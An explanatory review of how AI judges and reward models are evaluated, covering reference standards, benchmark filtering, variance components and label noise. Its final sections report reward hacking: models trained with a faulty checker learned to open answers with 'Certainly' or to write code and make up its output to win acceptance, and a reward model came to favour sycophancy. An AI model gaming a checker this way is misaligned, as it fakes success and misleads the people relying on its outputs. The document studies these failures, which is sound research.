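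For some questions, such as whether a chest X-ray shows pneumonia, there is rarely any tissue to examine, so investigators ask a panel of experts, who may see later scans and test results that the readers don't. An AI system's measured accuracy can depend heavily on who sits on the panel, as it did in a study cited by Olayinka (2026) in *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement*.

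The readers being evaluated should not be on the panel that sets the reference standard. Suppose three radiologists are each right on 80% of yes-or-no cases, make independent errors, and set the reference standard by majority vote. Each will match the majority 84% of the time, because a radiologist differs from it only when both of the others disagree with them. A fourth radiologist who is just as accurate but has no vote will match it only 74% of the time. Three people who answered by tossing coins would each match their own majority 75% of the time.

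Merely having seen the cases before may also give a reader an advantage. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) used X-rays on which earlier radiologists had drawn a box around the finding. One of the study's readers had rated some of these boxes before the reading began, and scored 87.1% on the 31 cases with familiar boxes and 77.6% on the other 49. Another reader, who had rated no boxes, also scored higher on the first group (67.7% against 53.1%), so those cases were probably just easier.

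### Enrichment and disputed cases

If five in 1,000 screened women have breast cancer, a radiologist has to read about 20,000 mammograms to see 100 cancers. Investigators therefore *enrich* the sample with abnormal cases. In Twilt and colleagues' study, for example, a third of the men had cancer.

Enrichment raises the share of positive calls that are right. For a radiologist with a hit rate of 85% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, about 81% of positive calls are right when a third of patients have cancer, but only 4% when five in 1,000 do. The hit and false-alarm rates stay the same as long as readers behave as usual, although readers who expect more disease may call more cases positive. Adding unusually hard cases lowers the hit rate, and an investigator can correct for that only by knowing how common such cases are in practice.

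Investigators may also drop cases on which the experts disagree, because they can't judge a reader's answer without a reliable label, and wrong labels lower the measured accuracy of even a perfect reader. But experts tend to disagree about difficult cases, so the remaining cases are easier than those readers see at work.

### How Multimodal RewardBench 2 selects its pairs

Multimodal RewardBench 2 (Hu et al., January 2026) has 1,000 preference pairs for each of four tasks: creating an image from text, editing an image, writing an answer that mixes text with images, and reasoning about images. Hu and colleagues chose the pairs for the first three tasks in several steps.

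Nine judge models first compared the responses in every pair in both orders, giving 18 verdicts per pair. The researchers discarded a pair if at least 90% of the verdicts (17 or 18) agreed. Three professional annotators then rated each remaining pair on a seven-point scale, without knowing which model had produced which response. The researchers dropped a pair if the highest and lowest ratings were more than four points apart, if the average fell between 3.0 and 4.0, or if the majority vote was a tie. The annotators rated about 5,900 pairs, and the researchers kept 3,000. On those, the annotators agreed with each other 95.6% of the time.

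Hu and colleagues explain that easy pairs are little help in detecting fine differences between reward models, and that removing them keeps annotators' time for informative comparisons. They interpret near-neutral ratings as real uncertainty, so those pairs have no clear preference for a judge to match.

The nine-judge filter ran before any person had rated the pairs, so it discarded pairs on which the judges agreed, even if they were wrong. An error that all nine judges share therefore can't lower their scores. By contrast, *VL-RewardBench* consists mostly of pairs that four small models all got wrong.

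Questions in the reasoning task have known answers, so the preferred response has the right answer and reasoning in which none of three annotators found a major error. The rejected response has either the wrong answer or the right answer with reasoning that all three annotators faulted. These pairs did not go through the nine-judge filter.

### What "above 90%" means for the human raters

The paper compares Gemini 3 Pro, its best judge model, at 75% to 80% accuracy, with humans at above 90%. The human figure measures how often the annotators who set the labels agreed on pairs that were kept partly because those annotators agreed.

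The exclusion rules would raise agreement even if the ratings were random. Ratings of 5 to 7 count as a preference for one response, 1 and 2 as a preference for the other, and 3 and 4 as ties. If every annotator picked a number from 1 to 7 at random, two annotators who both stated a preference would agree 52% of the time. The exclusion rules would keep 38% of the pairs, and agreement on those would be 85%. The real annotators clearly did much better than chance, but their 95.6% should be compared with a baseline of about 85%, not 50%. The company that employed them also reviewed disagreements and corrected some judgments, which would raise agreement further.

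The selection of pairs also biases the comparison with humans against the judge models, because the nine-judge filter removes pairs that are easy for models and the exclusion rules remove pairs that are hard for people. New annotators who judge the final pairs but don't help set the labels would give a fairer measure of human performance.

### Do the filtering judges lose points?

All nine filtering judges, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are also scored on the benchmark, and the filter may put them at a disadvantage compared with other models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a filtering judge and a model not used in the filter are each right on 800 of 1,000 pairs. The filter discards 400 pairs on which the judges' consensus is nearly always right. The filtering judge nearly always agrees with the consensus, so it is right on 380 of the discarded pairs and scores 420 out of 600,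 or 70%, on the rest. The other model makes somewhat different mistakes and is right on only 360 of the discarded pairs, so it scores 440 out of 600, or 73%.

Hu and colleagues argue that the filter removes only nearly trivial pairs because its judges are varied and its threshold is high. Their reasoning task was not filtered, so it allows a rough check. Gemini 3 Pro, which was not a filtering judge, led GPT-5 by 1.1 to 3.9 points on the filtered tasks and by 9.3 points on reasoning, so the filter is unlikely to explain much of its lead. Qwen3-VL-32B, which was not a filtering judge either, was about a point ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was one, on each filtered task and about a point behind it on reasoning. A small bias from the filter would produce this pattern, but so could chance or a difference between the tasks.

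The researchers could measure the effect by having people label a random sample of the discarded pairs. In the invented example, the filtering judge was right on 95% of the 400 discarded pairs and 70% of the 600 kept ones, so its true accuracy across all 1,000 pairs was 80%.

Scores also depend on which systems produced the responses. In 57.4% of the benchmark's pairs, both responses come from the same model, and judges are less accurate on these pairs. On the text-to-image task, Gemini 3 Pro scored 70.4% on same-model pairs and 79.7% on the rest. Its overall score of 74.4% may therefore understate its accuracy for a developer comparing different systems and overstate it for one choosing among several outputs of one system.

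### The 2025 predecessor

In *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025), three experts judged whether each response to an open-ended question was correct and which response was better. A majority vote decided correctness. The researchers excluded comparisons in which the three experts gave three different answers or the majority called the responses equal. They did not use a panel of judge models to remove easy pairs.

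For knowledge and math questions, one model wrote ten answers to each question, and the researchers paired a right answer with a wrong one. They dropped the 20% of questions on which all ten answers were right or all were wrong. Experts then checked the reasoning behind the right answers, and the researchers removed a further 40% of samples because that reasoning was flawed. Many of the other categories, such as short questions about photographs, use answers from existing datasets.

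The researchers raised agreement mainly by improving the instructions. In pilot studies, some annotators had marked down responses over details that nobody could settle from the image, such as whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil, so they told annotators to look for major errors and omissions instead. Unanimous agreement about correctness rose from 61% to 75%, which means that any two annotators agreed about 83% of the time. The newer benchmark's figure is higher, at 95.6%, but it excludes disputed pairs, so it doesn't show that the newer annotators were more consistent.

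### Scores on the two benchmarks

Several papers from the second half of 2026 report scores on Multimodal RewardBench 2. *RubricRM* (Kan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained models that write a scoring rubric for each prompt before comparing two images. *CheckDistill* (Cai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on detailed checklists so that it can score edited images without writing a checklist out. The January scores in the table, from Hu and colleagues, are now mainly of historical interest.

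| Judge | Reported | Text-to-image | Image editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheckDistill | October 2026 | – | 72.3% |
| RubricRM (9 billion parameters) | August 2026 | 72.0% | 75.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | August 2026 | 70.8% | – |
| GPT-5.4 | August 2026 | 67.5% | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | January 2026 | 74.4% | 74.9% |
| GPT-5 | January 2026 | 70.5% | 73.8% |

With 1,000 pairs per task, each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so RubricRM's half-point lead over Gemini 3 Pro on editing means little. Some published figures may not be new measurements. *Think Before You Score* (2026) gives Gemini 3.1 Pro 74.9% on editing, the same score Hu and colleagues measured for Gemini 3 Pro. The strongest models of late 2026 are not among those scored.

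Researchers also filtered the data used to train these reward models. Of the pairs they annotated themselves, Kan and colleagues kept only those for which all three experts preferred the same image and the scores differed by more than five points out of ten. Cai, Gao and colleagues removed examples whose automatic scores contradicted human preferences. The training and test data may therefore contain few close comparisons, although a reward model will have to score them when developers use it.

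On the 2025 benchmark, the best judges originally scored 72.0%. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (October 2026), Li, Fan and colleagues reported 73.3% for a reward model trained without human preference labels. They tested it on the 4,711 publicly available pairs, on which GPT-4o scores 72.8%.

### Does the case need the image?

Some pairs in the 2025 benchmark can be judged without the image. Its 508 bias questions each show a person and ask, for example, whether the person is rich or poor. The response labelled better is always "unclear", so a judge could get every one of these pairs right by always choosing that word.

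These questions can reverse the ranking of two reward models. Li, Fan and colleagues built theirs by adding a small scoring component, or *head*, to a vision-language model whose weights they left unchanged. On the bias questions, the head scored 99.8% with a two-billion-parameter model and 18.7% with an eight-billion-parameter one. The researchers attribute the gap to response length, because the two heads' scores moved in opposite directions as responses got longer. The smaller model scored higher overall, 70.8% to 65.9%, but the larger one scored higher when the safety questions were excluded, 65.8% to 60.2%.

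Lotfinia and colleagues examined the same problem in radiology. They gave 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays to several vision-language models and to *text-only controls*, language models that received the question but no image. They also swapped in X-rays from other patients. A model that relied on the image should have changed its answer when the new X-ray had the opposite label for the finding in question, and kept its answer when the label was the same.

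| Model | Accuracy on all questions | Balanced accuracy where the image is needed | Correct answers changed, opposite label | Correct answers changed, same label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 68.8% | 63.4% | 53.6% | 22.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.0% | 61.0% | 48.4% | 25.7% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 58.2% | 57.4% | 53.5% | 23.9% |
| MedGemma-27B-text (no image) | 55.3% | 53.0% | 0% | 0% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 47.9% | 50.0% | 0% | 0% |
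| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 46.6% | 48.9% | 15.0% | 13.6% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of a reader's accuracy on positive cases and accuracy on negative cases, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%. LLaVA-Med-7B answered yes to everything. Mistral changed its answers about as often when the label stayed the same as when it was reversed, so its answers did not follow the finding. The top three models in the table used the image, but each kept about half of its correct answers when the X-ray had the opposite label.

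Replacing the image with an unrelated one is more informative than removing it. When the researchers replaced every X-ray with a photograph of a cat, the three models that used the image answered "no" whenever they answered a question about a finding, so their accuracy depended only on how often "no" was correct. Most of Gemma's responses were refusals stating that the image did not show a chest.

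Three radiologists read some of the same cases as the models. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two of the radiologists scored 86.0% and 82.0%, while the models scored between 50.0% and 73.0%. On another set of 80 cases, all of which had the finding, the three radiologists scored 81.3%, 73.8% and 58.8%, the text-only control scored 83.8%, and LLaVA-Med-7B scored 100%. Because this set had no negative cases, a model that always answered yes would score 100%.

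One-sided samples can make judges of AI answers look more accurate than they are in the same way. In Multimodal RewardBench 2's reasoning task, GPT-5 tended to favor responses that contained images. When one response had images and the other was only text, it chose correctly 88.2% of the time if the better response had images, but only 38.9% if it did not. Hu and colleagues could detect this because they included both kinds of pair.

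Lotfinia and colleagues also blacked out the part of the X-ray that earlier radiologists had boxed as containing the finding. This changed 38.4% of one radiologist's correct answers but only 13.3% of another's, so a reader who keeps an answer when the marked evidence is gone hasn't necessarily ignored the image. The boxes were also an imperfect reference standard, since one of the radiologists thought only half of the boxes in the balanced set covered the finding's main location.

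The swap test could be adapted to judges of answers about images, though Lotfinia and colleagues tested only models that answer questions. For the restroom pair, an investigator could first show the judge the question and both responses without the photo. If judges often pick the better response across many such pairs, the text alone reveals the labels. The investigator could then swap in a photo of a restroom with two sinks and four mirrors, which makes the other response's count correct. A judge that uses the image should reverse its verdict for this photo but keep it for a photo of a different restroom with three sinks and three mirrors.

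### Equal scores, different reward models

Two reward models can earn the same score by being good at different things, even when every pair requires the image. Li, Fan and colleagues trained two heads on the same two-billion-parameter model, each with 15,000 pairs of a real caption and a version with an error inserted, such as a red fence turned blue. They trained one head on the errors that CLIP, an older model that matches images with text, detected most easily, and the other on the errors that CLIP detected least.

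On the 2025 benchmark without its safety questions, the first head scored 59.7% and the second 60.3%. On the hallucination pairs in *VL-RewardBench*, where one response describes something that isn't in the image, they scored 72.0% and 78.4%. There are about 750 of these pairs, so chance in the choice of pairs is unlikely to explain the 6.4-point gap. On the reasoning pairs, the first head did better, with 63.4% against 56.8%, but there are only 318 of these pairs, so this gap is less certain.

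*Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a similar result. Two versions of a reward model both predicted human preferences 66.3% of the time, but only the full version kept nearly all of its base model's visual reasoning ability. The other version was trained without one part of the method.

Developers mostly want to know whether a high score means that the reward model will work well in practice, and two studies differ on this. Hu and colleagues used seven judge models to choose the best of eight responses, and the judges' benchmark scores correlated with the quality of the chosen responses at above 0.8 on every task. Li, Fan and colleagues found no such relationship among their heads. When they retrained one head on right and wrong outputs from the models it would be used with, its overall score on *VL-RewardBench* fell to 61.5%, from 66.9% for the earlier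 head of the same size. But choosing captions with the retrained head reduced the share that mentioned absent objects by 5.1 percentage points, while choosing with the earlier heads had not reduced it.

The two results are compatible. Hu and colleagues' judges ranged from weak to strong, and a broad test can separate judges that differ that much. The heads were much closer in quality, so what each had learned from its training pairs mattered more. The 5.1-point improvement may be somewhat overstated, because the same automatic check for absent objects supplied the training labels and measured the result.

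### When there is no agreed truth

When no biopsy, follow-up or independent panel is available, investigators can use *latent-class* methods, which treat the truth as an unknown and estimate it from the readers' verdicts alone. Dawid and Skene published the best-known version in 1979 to estimate clinicians' error rates.

The procedure starts with a provisional label for each case, such as the majority verdict. It uses these labels to estimate each reader's hit and false-alarm rates, then uses those rates to recalculate the probability that each case is positive. It repeats these two steps until the estimates stabilize.

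This lets a good reader outvote two poor ones. Suppose half the cases are positive. Reader A has a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, while B and C each have a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 40%. A calls a case positive, and B and C call it negative. A's call multiplies the odds that the case is positive by 0.95/0.05, or 19. Each negative call multiplies them by 0.40/0.60, or about 0.67. The resulting odds are 8.4 to 1, so the case is 89% likely to be positive.

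The method assumes that every case has one true label, that each reader's error rates are the same for all cases of a given class, and that readers make independent errors given the true label. The last assumption is especially doubtful for judge models. Suppose B and C are copies of one model that is right 70% of the time, and A is an unrelated judge that is right 90% of the time. B and C always agree, which independent readers would do only if both were always right, so the method estimates their accuracy at 100%. It then estimates A's accuracy at 66%, the rate at which A agrees with them, and ranks A last even though A is the most accurate.

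Three readers aren't enough to reveal the problem. Their yes-or-no verdicts can form eight patterns, with seven independent frequencies. The model also has seven quantities to estimate (two error rates per reader and the share of positive cases), so it can fit the data closely even when its assumptions are wrong. A fourth reader allows some checking, but a small set of cases with verified labels is a better safeguard.

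In *visual grading* studies, radiologists rate how clearly they can see particular anatomical structures, such as the edges of the small vessels in the lung. They aren't looking for disease, so these studies don't need a reference standard for whether disease is present. To compare a new scanner setting with an existing one, an investigator can plot the two sets of ratings against each other like an ROC curve. An area under the curve above 0.5 would mean that images from the new setting tend to get higher ratings.

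This assumes that radiologists use the scale the same way in both settings, and that clearer anatomy makes disease easier to find. A smoother image may look better but still hide a small tumor. Raters of AI answers could likewise grade whether a response is specific and easy to follow without knowing the right answer, but they might well prefer the response describing two sinks and four mirrors even if those counts are wrong.

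Olayinka instead estimates how often an AI system would agree with a future qualified reader. Five pathologists had looked for cell nuclei at 1,144 places on breast-cancer slides, first without suggestions from an algorithm and later with them. Olayinka compared their answers with the fixed output of a separate AI system. On average, the pathologists agreed with that system 54.7% of the time in both conditions.

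The average stayed stable even though many individual judgments changed. In 19.6% of the 5,188 instances where a pathologist judged the same place in both conditions, the pathologist switched between agreeing and disagreeing with the AI system. These switches nearly canceled out, with 515 in one direction and 503 in the other. The suggestions may not have caused them, since pathologists always worked without suggestions first, and they also change their minds when the task stays the same. But anyone who scored the AI system against one pathologist's labels could have marked many individual answers differently depending on which session the labels came from.

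The approach assumes that the five pathologists are typical of future readers, and it doesn't show whether the AI system is right. The estimated level of agreement ranged from about 41% to 65%, depending mostly on how the statistical model linked the AI system's answers to the pathologists' and on which of the five slides it included. The estimated difference between the two conditions stayed within about one percentage point of zero across these models. In simulations, however, the two main models gave wrong estimates of this difference when the link between AI and human answers changed from one condition to the other.

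The choice of cases matters here too. Without suggestions, the pathologists reported a nucleus at 87% of the places where the AI system reported one, and at 81% of the places where it didn't. A system that reported a nucleus everywhere would therefore have agreed with them about 84% of the time, far more often than the system Olayinka studied.

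## Variance decomposition and label noise

A developer with a budget for 3,000 ratings could buy one rating of each of 3,000 answers, ratings from three people on each of 1,000 answers, or three ratings from one person on each of 1,000 answers. The best choice depends on why ratings vary. The intraclass correlation doesn't show why, because its error term combines a rater's lasting opinion of a particular answer with momentary carelessness.

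### The four parts of a rating

If several raters score the same answers more than once, an investigator can split each score into parts:

score = overall average + case + reader + reader-by-case + repeat

Suppose the average score is 5 out of 10, and a rater gives a 6 to the answer that counts the sinks and mirrors correctly but invents a hand dryer. Raters in general score this answer 2 points above average (case). This rater scores everything 1 point lower than others do (reader) and minds invented objects more, so they take another point off this answer (reader-by-case). Today the rater was in a hurry and scored it 1 point higher than usual (repeat). The sum is 5 + 2 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 6.

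The variance of each part is its *variance component*. The reader part is severity, which can change whether an answer passes a fixed score but not which of two responses a rater prefers. The reader-by-case part is a stable personal difference that can change this preference, and the same rater will repeat it if asked again. The repeat part is momentary inconsistency, which averages out over repeated ratings.

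Repeated ratings separate personal differences from inconsistency, but repeats from a single judge can't separate that judge's personal differences from real differences in quality. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small OpenAI models scored text responses to 29 questions 50 times. Inconsistency between runs made up about 42% of the variance in GPT-4o-mini's scores and 23% in GPT-4.1-mini's. The paper treats differences between questions as real differences in quality, but they also include each judge's personal differences.

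### Generalizability theory

*Generalizability theory*, which Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book, uses variance components to estimate how dependable a set of ratings is. The Obuchowski–Rockette model splits up the variation in readers' AUCs under each treatment, while generalizability theory usually splits up the variation in the ratings themselves. Differences between cases are a source of error when a reader study compares treatments, but in generalizability theory they are usually what the investigator wants to measure.

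A *G study* estimates the variance components from a pilot, and a *D study* uses them to predict how reliable other designs would be. Song, Lee and Jiao (2025), in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, did this for 120 essays by 30 learners of Chinese, scored by two trained human raters and seven language models. The human scores were more reliable overall, and combining human and model scores improved reliability. The newest models tested were from the Gemini 2.0 generation, so the human raters' advantage may no longer hold.

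If *n* raters each score every answer *m* times, the reliability of their average score for ranking answers is:

relative reliability = σ²_case / [σ²_case + σ²_reader-by-case / n + σ²_repeat / (n × m)]

This is the share of the variance in the average scores that comes from the case component. *Absolute reliability* also counts reader severity as error, by adding σ²_reader / n to the denominator, and is the measure to use when scores have to pass a fixed threshold. More complicated designs add more terms in the same way. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) crosses patients with models, prompt templates, formats and views of the data, which gives 31 variance components.

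Suppose, with invented numbers, that the variance components are 0.50 for case, 0.10 for reader, 0.25 for reader-by-case and 0.15 for repeat. They add up to 1, so each is also that component's share of the variance of a single rating.

| Ratings of each answer | Relative reliability | Absolute reliability |
|---|---|---|
| One rater, once | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| One rater, three times | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Three raters, once each | 0.79 | 0.75 |

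Three ratings from one person reduce only the repeat part, from 0.15 to 0.05. One rating from each of three people also reduces the reader-by-case part, from 0.25 to 0.08. No number of repeats could raise the single rater's relative reliability above 0.67. A developer who checked only repeatability would find a correlation of 0.83 between two of this rater's sessions, because the rater's personal deviations on particular cases repeat just as real differences between cases do.

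The relative figures assume that the same people score every answer. In crowd work, different people usually score different answers, so a harsh rater lowers the scores of some answers and not others. Differences in severity then add to the error even when the scores are used only to rank answers, so the absolute figures apply.

However, if the developer wants only a system's average score, and each rating comes from a different person, rating 3,000 answers once gives a smaller standard error (0.018) than rating 1,000 answers three times (0.026). Extra raters per answer are more useful when the label on each answer matters.

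### How much depends on the judge model

A component's share of the variance can be very different for an average than for a single rating. If one rater with the components above scores 100 of a system's answers, the case, reader-by-case and repeat components of the average's variance shrink to a total of 0.009. The severity component stays at 0.10 because severity affects every score alike, so its share rises from 10% for a single rating to 92% for the average. The usual standard error, calculated from the spread of the 100 scores, is 0.095, while the true one is 0.33. With 10,000 answers, the usual figure falls to 0.0095, but the true one is still 0.32.

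*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) measured this problem in judge models. One of its datasets came from AILuminate, a benchmark that tests whether language models give unsafe responses. Four models answered 36 prompts, for a total of 141 responses excluding three refusals. Three judge models classified the responses as safe or unsafe, using five wordings of the instructions and eight repeats.

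The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average safety score. Differences between judges on particular responses added 16.7%, and differences in how judges reacted to the wording added 12.4%. Differences between responses within the same hazard category contributed 20.8%, while wording by itself contributed less than 0.5%. Repeat noise was large for single verdicts but also contributed less than 0.5% of the variance in the average. About 94% of the responses were clearly safe, and the judges disagreed mostly about the rest.

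In this application and another on political ideology, naive standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones. Using three judges and three wordings without repeats, instead of one judge and one wording, would cut the standard error by 49% but require nine times as many calls. Running all 120 combinations of judge, wording and repeat would reduce it by only a further 5%.

The 43.8% figure is uncertain because it depends on the averages of only three judges. When Messing left out one judge at a time, the three judge-related terms together still made up 68% to 83% of the variance. The 43.8% figure applies to one system's safety score, not to the difference between two systems. That difference depends on the treatment-by-reader term, which Messing's decomposition does not estimate. MLCommons, which publishes AILuminate, funded Messing's work.

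Messing found a very different pattern on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Differences between questions within a subject made up 72.2% of the variance, compared with 2.7% for all the wording terms together. MMLU is scored with an answer key and needs no judge, so this result shows that adding questions is the best use of an evaluation budget when scoring is mechanical. It doesn't show that judges matter less for factual questions. Even the small effect of wording depended on which wordings Messing included. A fifth version omitted the instruction to answer with a letter, which caused many responses to be cut off. Counting those responses as wrong would have raised the share due to wording to 70%.

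Averaging over judges can also improve individual labels. On 4,676 pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better response, averaging scores over three judges and five wordings raised agreement with the human vote to 72.5%, from 67.0% for a single judge. When judges compared the two responses directly, the gain was smaller, from 68.3% to 69.6%.

The relative sizes of the variance components change from task to task. In *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026), the identity of the judge explained 43.8% of the variance in scores for summaries, but only 0.6% for translations. For math, the interaction between judge and prompting strategy explained more of the variance (29.7%) than the judge alone (22.2%). A developer therefore needs to run a pilot on the actual task instead of reusing estimates from another one.

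### Rewording compared with repetition

A judge that changes its verdict when the instructions are reworded may be responding to the wording, or it may be inconsistent even when the prompt stays the same. To separate these explanations, *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) gave 25 judge models each item four times, twice with each of two wordings of the instructions. For example, one wording asked whether a statement was "factually correct" and the other whether it was "accurate". The effect of rewording is the agreement between wordings minus the agreement between identical prompts.

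| Task | Average change in agreement |
|---|---|
| Rating a summary's coherence from 1 to 5 | −18.1 points |
| Deciding whether a statement is correct | −5.7 points |
| Choosing the response people preferred | −4.5 points |
| Choosing the more relevant passage | −3.4 points |

Claude Haiku gave the same coherence rating 99.8% of the time when the prompt was identical, but 79.2% of the time when the wording changed. Much of the drop in agreement on coherence comes from the five-point scale, which gives a judge more ways to change its answer. When Bellibatlu and colleagues reduced the ratings to high and low, the average drop shrank to 7.4 points.

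The 25 judges come from only eight developers. After allowing for similarities between models from the same developer, the researchers could conclude only for coherence and correctness that the loss exceeded two points. They set the two-point threshold after seeing some of the results, so the evidence is weaker than if they had set it in advance.

Subtracting repeat noise can make an inconsistent judge look robust to rewording. One version of DeepSeek V4 Flash agreed with itself on coherence 63.0% of the time with identical prompts and 62.8% with different wordings. The difference is almost zero only because the judge was already so inconsistent on identical prompts. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore don't interpret results when agreement on identical prompts is below 90%. They also found that Haiku's agreement with itself on coherence fell to 68.4% when they ran it through agent software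 in batches of 50, so repeatability depends on the setup as well as the model.

These results are compatible with Messing's finding that wording hardly affects the average, because verdicts that become harsher can cancel out those that become more lenient. A developer who uses each verdict as a training label still gets different labels when the wording changes.

### Evidence from images and video

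These studies of judge models used text. Several published studies measure some of the four components for judges of answers about images, but none seems to separate all four.

*Look Before You Commit* (2026) reports three GPT-4o judging runs on the same answers to questions about images. The average scores were 32.1, 32.2 and 31.7, so repeating the judging barely changed the average, though individual scores could still have changed a lot. The difference between two versions of the system was −0.27 points, with a 95% interval from −2.47 to 2.03. The sample of questions therefore appears to have contributed far more uncertainty than the repeated judging.

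In *VideoFDB* (2026), three judge models scored spoken responses to 105 video clips. They disagreed more about visual grounding (whether a response used what was visible) than about fluency, though 80.6% of the comparisons between judges on visual grounding were still within one point on a scale from 0 to 5. The judges worked from a written description of the visual cue, so they would probably differ more if they had to find the cue themselves.

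Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, tested seven models with small changes to the instructions, such as typos, line breaks and synonyms. Their index of sensitivity to these changes ranged from 0.16 to 1.32 when the models judged generated or edited images, but was mostly below 0.30 when they judged text. The image tasks used 11-point scales and the text tasks used scales of two to five points, so the difference may not be due to images alone.

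Researchers who study video quality have separated human ratings into components for years. *A Simple Model for Subject Behavior in Subjective Experiments* (2020) treats a score as the sum of the video's true quality, the rater's bias, and random error whose size differs between raters. This lets an investigator give a careless rater less weight instead of discarding all of that rater's scores. *Recover Subjective Quality Scores from Noisy Measurements* (2016) also allows for videos whose content is harder to rate consistently. Neither model has a separate term for a rater's taste in particular videos, so differences in taste count as inconsistency.

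The variance components also depend on the rating task. According to *Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026), annotators varied less when they marked the flawed regions of a generated image than when they rated the whole image. Asking raters to mark each false statement in an answer about an image might similarly reduce disagreement.

### How wrong labels change measured accuracy

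Noise in the labels affects the score of any judge that an investigator compares with them. For a choice between two responses, a judge matches the label if both are right or both are wrong. If the judge is right with probability *a*, the label is right with probability *q*, and their errors are independent:

measured accuracy = a × q + (1 − a) × (1 − q)

If labels are binary and errors are independent, a judge that is right 90% of the time, scored against labels that are right 85% of the time, scores 78%: 76.5% from cases where both are right and 1.5% from cases where both are wrong. A perfect judge would score 85%. Label noise also shrinks the measured gap between judges. A judge that is right 80% of the time scores 71%, so a true gap of 10 points appears as 7.

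An investigator who knows *q* can reverse the calculation:

a = [measured accuracy − (1 − q)] / (2q − 1)

The correction fails if the judge and the labels tend to be wrong on the same cases. With the same error rates (10% for the judge and 15% for the labels), measured accuracy is 75% plus twice the share of cases on which both are wrong. It ranges from 75%, if they are never wrong together, to 95%, if the labels contain every error the judge makes. A perfect judge would score only 85%. At 95%, the correction would give an impossible accuracy of 114%, but a smaller overlap could give a plausible figure that is still too high.

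Errors can overlap without shared bias, because some cases are hard for everyone. Suppose half the pairs are easy, and both the judge and the labels are always right on those. On the other half, the judge is right 80% of the time and the labels 70%, with independent errors. The overall rates are still 90% and 85%, but measured accuracy is 81%, instead of the 78% expected if errors were independent across all pairs. This is probably common, since *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) describes preference labels as noisier for complex or ambiguous prompts.

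### Random errors in training labels

Random label errors mostly weaken the preferences a reward model learns without reversing them. Suppose raters would prefer response A to response B 90% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the best-fitting difference in scores is ln(0.90/0.10), or 2.20. If 20% of the labels are flipped at random, A wins only 74% of the comparisons, and the best-fitting difference falls to 1.05. The reward model still ranks A above B, but by less than half the margin. Detecting a slight preference also takes almost three times as many labels as it would without the errors.

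*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) shows the same separation between ranking and margin. Wu trained reward models on text preference pairs after randomly swapping between 0% and 50% of the labels. Swapping 10% reduced pairwise accuracy by only 0.9 points. The average margin between preferred and rejected responses halved when about 16% of labels were swapped for a small model and about 33% for a larger one. A developer who monitored only accuracy could miss much of this decline in margin.

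The harm from label noise also depends on which labels are wrong. Wu swapped 30% of the labels in two other ways, choosing either the clearest or the closest pairs. Swapping the clearest pairs left the signal largely intact, while swapping the closest pairs nearly destroyed it. Since human raters probably make more mistakes on close pairs, experiments with uniformly random swaps may understate the harm from real noise.

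Wu also used the reward models to choose the best of up to 64 responses. With half the labels swapped, the reward model's choices were no better than random, yet its scores for the chosen responses still rose as the number of candidates grew. Wu measured quality with the reward model trained on the original labels, so the test doesn't directly measure what people want.

Label noise did more harm in other experiments. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) reports that accuracy falls sharply as the share of flipped labels rises, and less sharply with training methods designed to resist noise. The language models in these experiments were trained directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model, which may explain some of the difference.

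To train a multimodal reward model, Yang, Huang and colleagues (*Entropy-Guided Data-Efficient Training for Multimodal Reasoning Reward Models*, 2026) used uncertainty in a model's responses to identify unreliable data and to introduce harder examples gradually. Their model outperformed earlier ones on three benchmarks. Because they changed both which data they used and in what order, the result does not show how much of the gain came from removing noise.

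### Systematic errors in training

A reward model can learn a systematic error as if it were part of quality. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers biases that arise when raters share working conditions, and gives the example of a preference that shifts from 50% to 53%, a difference of only 0.12 in the reward model's scores. If the shift always favors the same kind of wording, collecting more labels will reinforce it instead of averaging it out, and training a language model on the scores can then amplify it. The paper's argument is theoretical, and it does not measure the effect in real raters.

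*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model trained on preferences that a Gemma model gave while following Anthropic's written principles for Claude. Those principles discourage flattering the user, but the reward model still gave sycophancy a positive weight. The researchers could see this because the reward model scores named qualities, and they could then forbid positive weights for undesirable ones. The same bias would be harder to find in an ordinary reward model.

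The difference between random and systematic errors is clearest when developers use a fallible checker to train a language model by reinforcement learning. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models to add and subtract decimals and deliberately introduced errors into the checker. Moderate random errors mainly delayed learning. Rejecting correct answers in a particular format also mainly delayed learning, because the model learned to avoid that format.

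Wrongly accepting answers did more harm when the model could learn what triggered the acceptance. In one version, the checker accepted anything containing "Certainly". The model began its answers with that word and mostly kept reasoning correctly, but it stopped improving. When the trigger was "python", the model learned to write code and make up its output. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reports final accuracies of 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python", compared with 85.6% with a correct checker. A language model could learn a similar shortcut from a multimodal reward model that favored responses with more visual detail, whether or not the detail was true.

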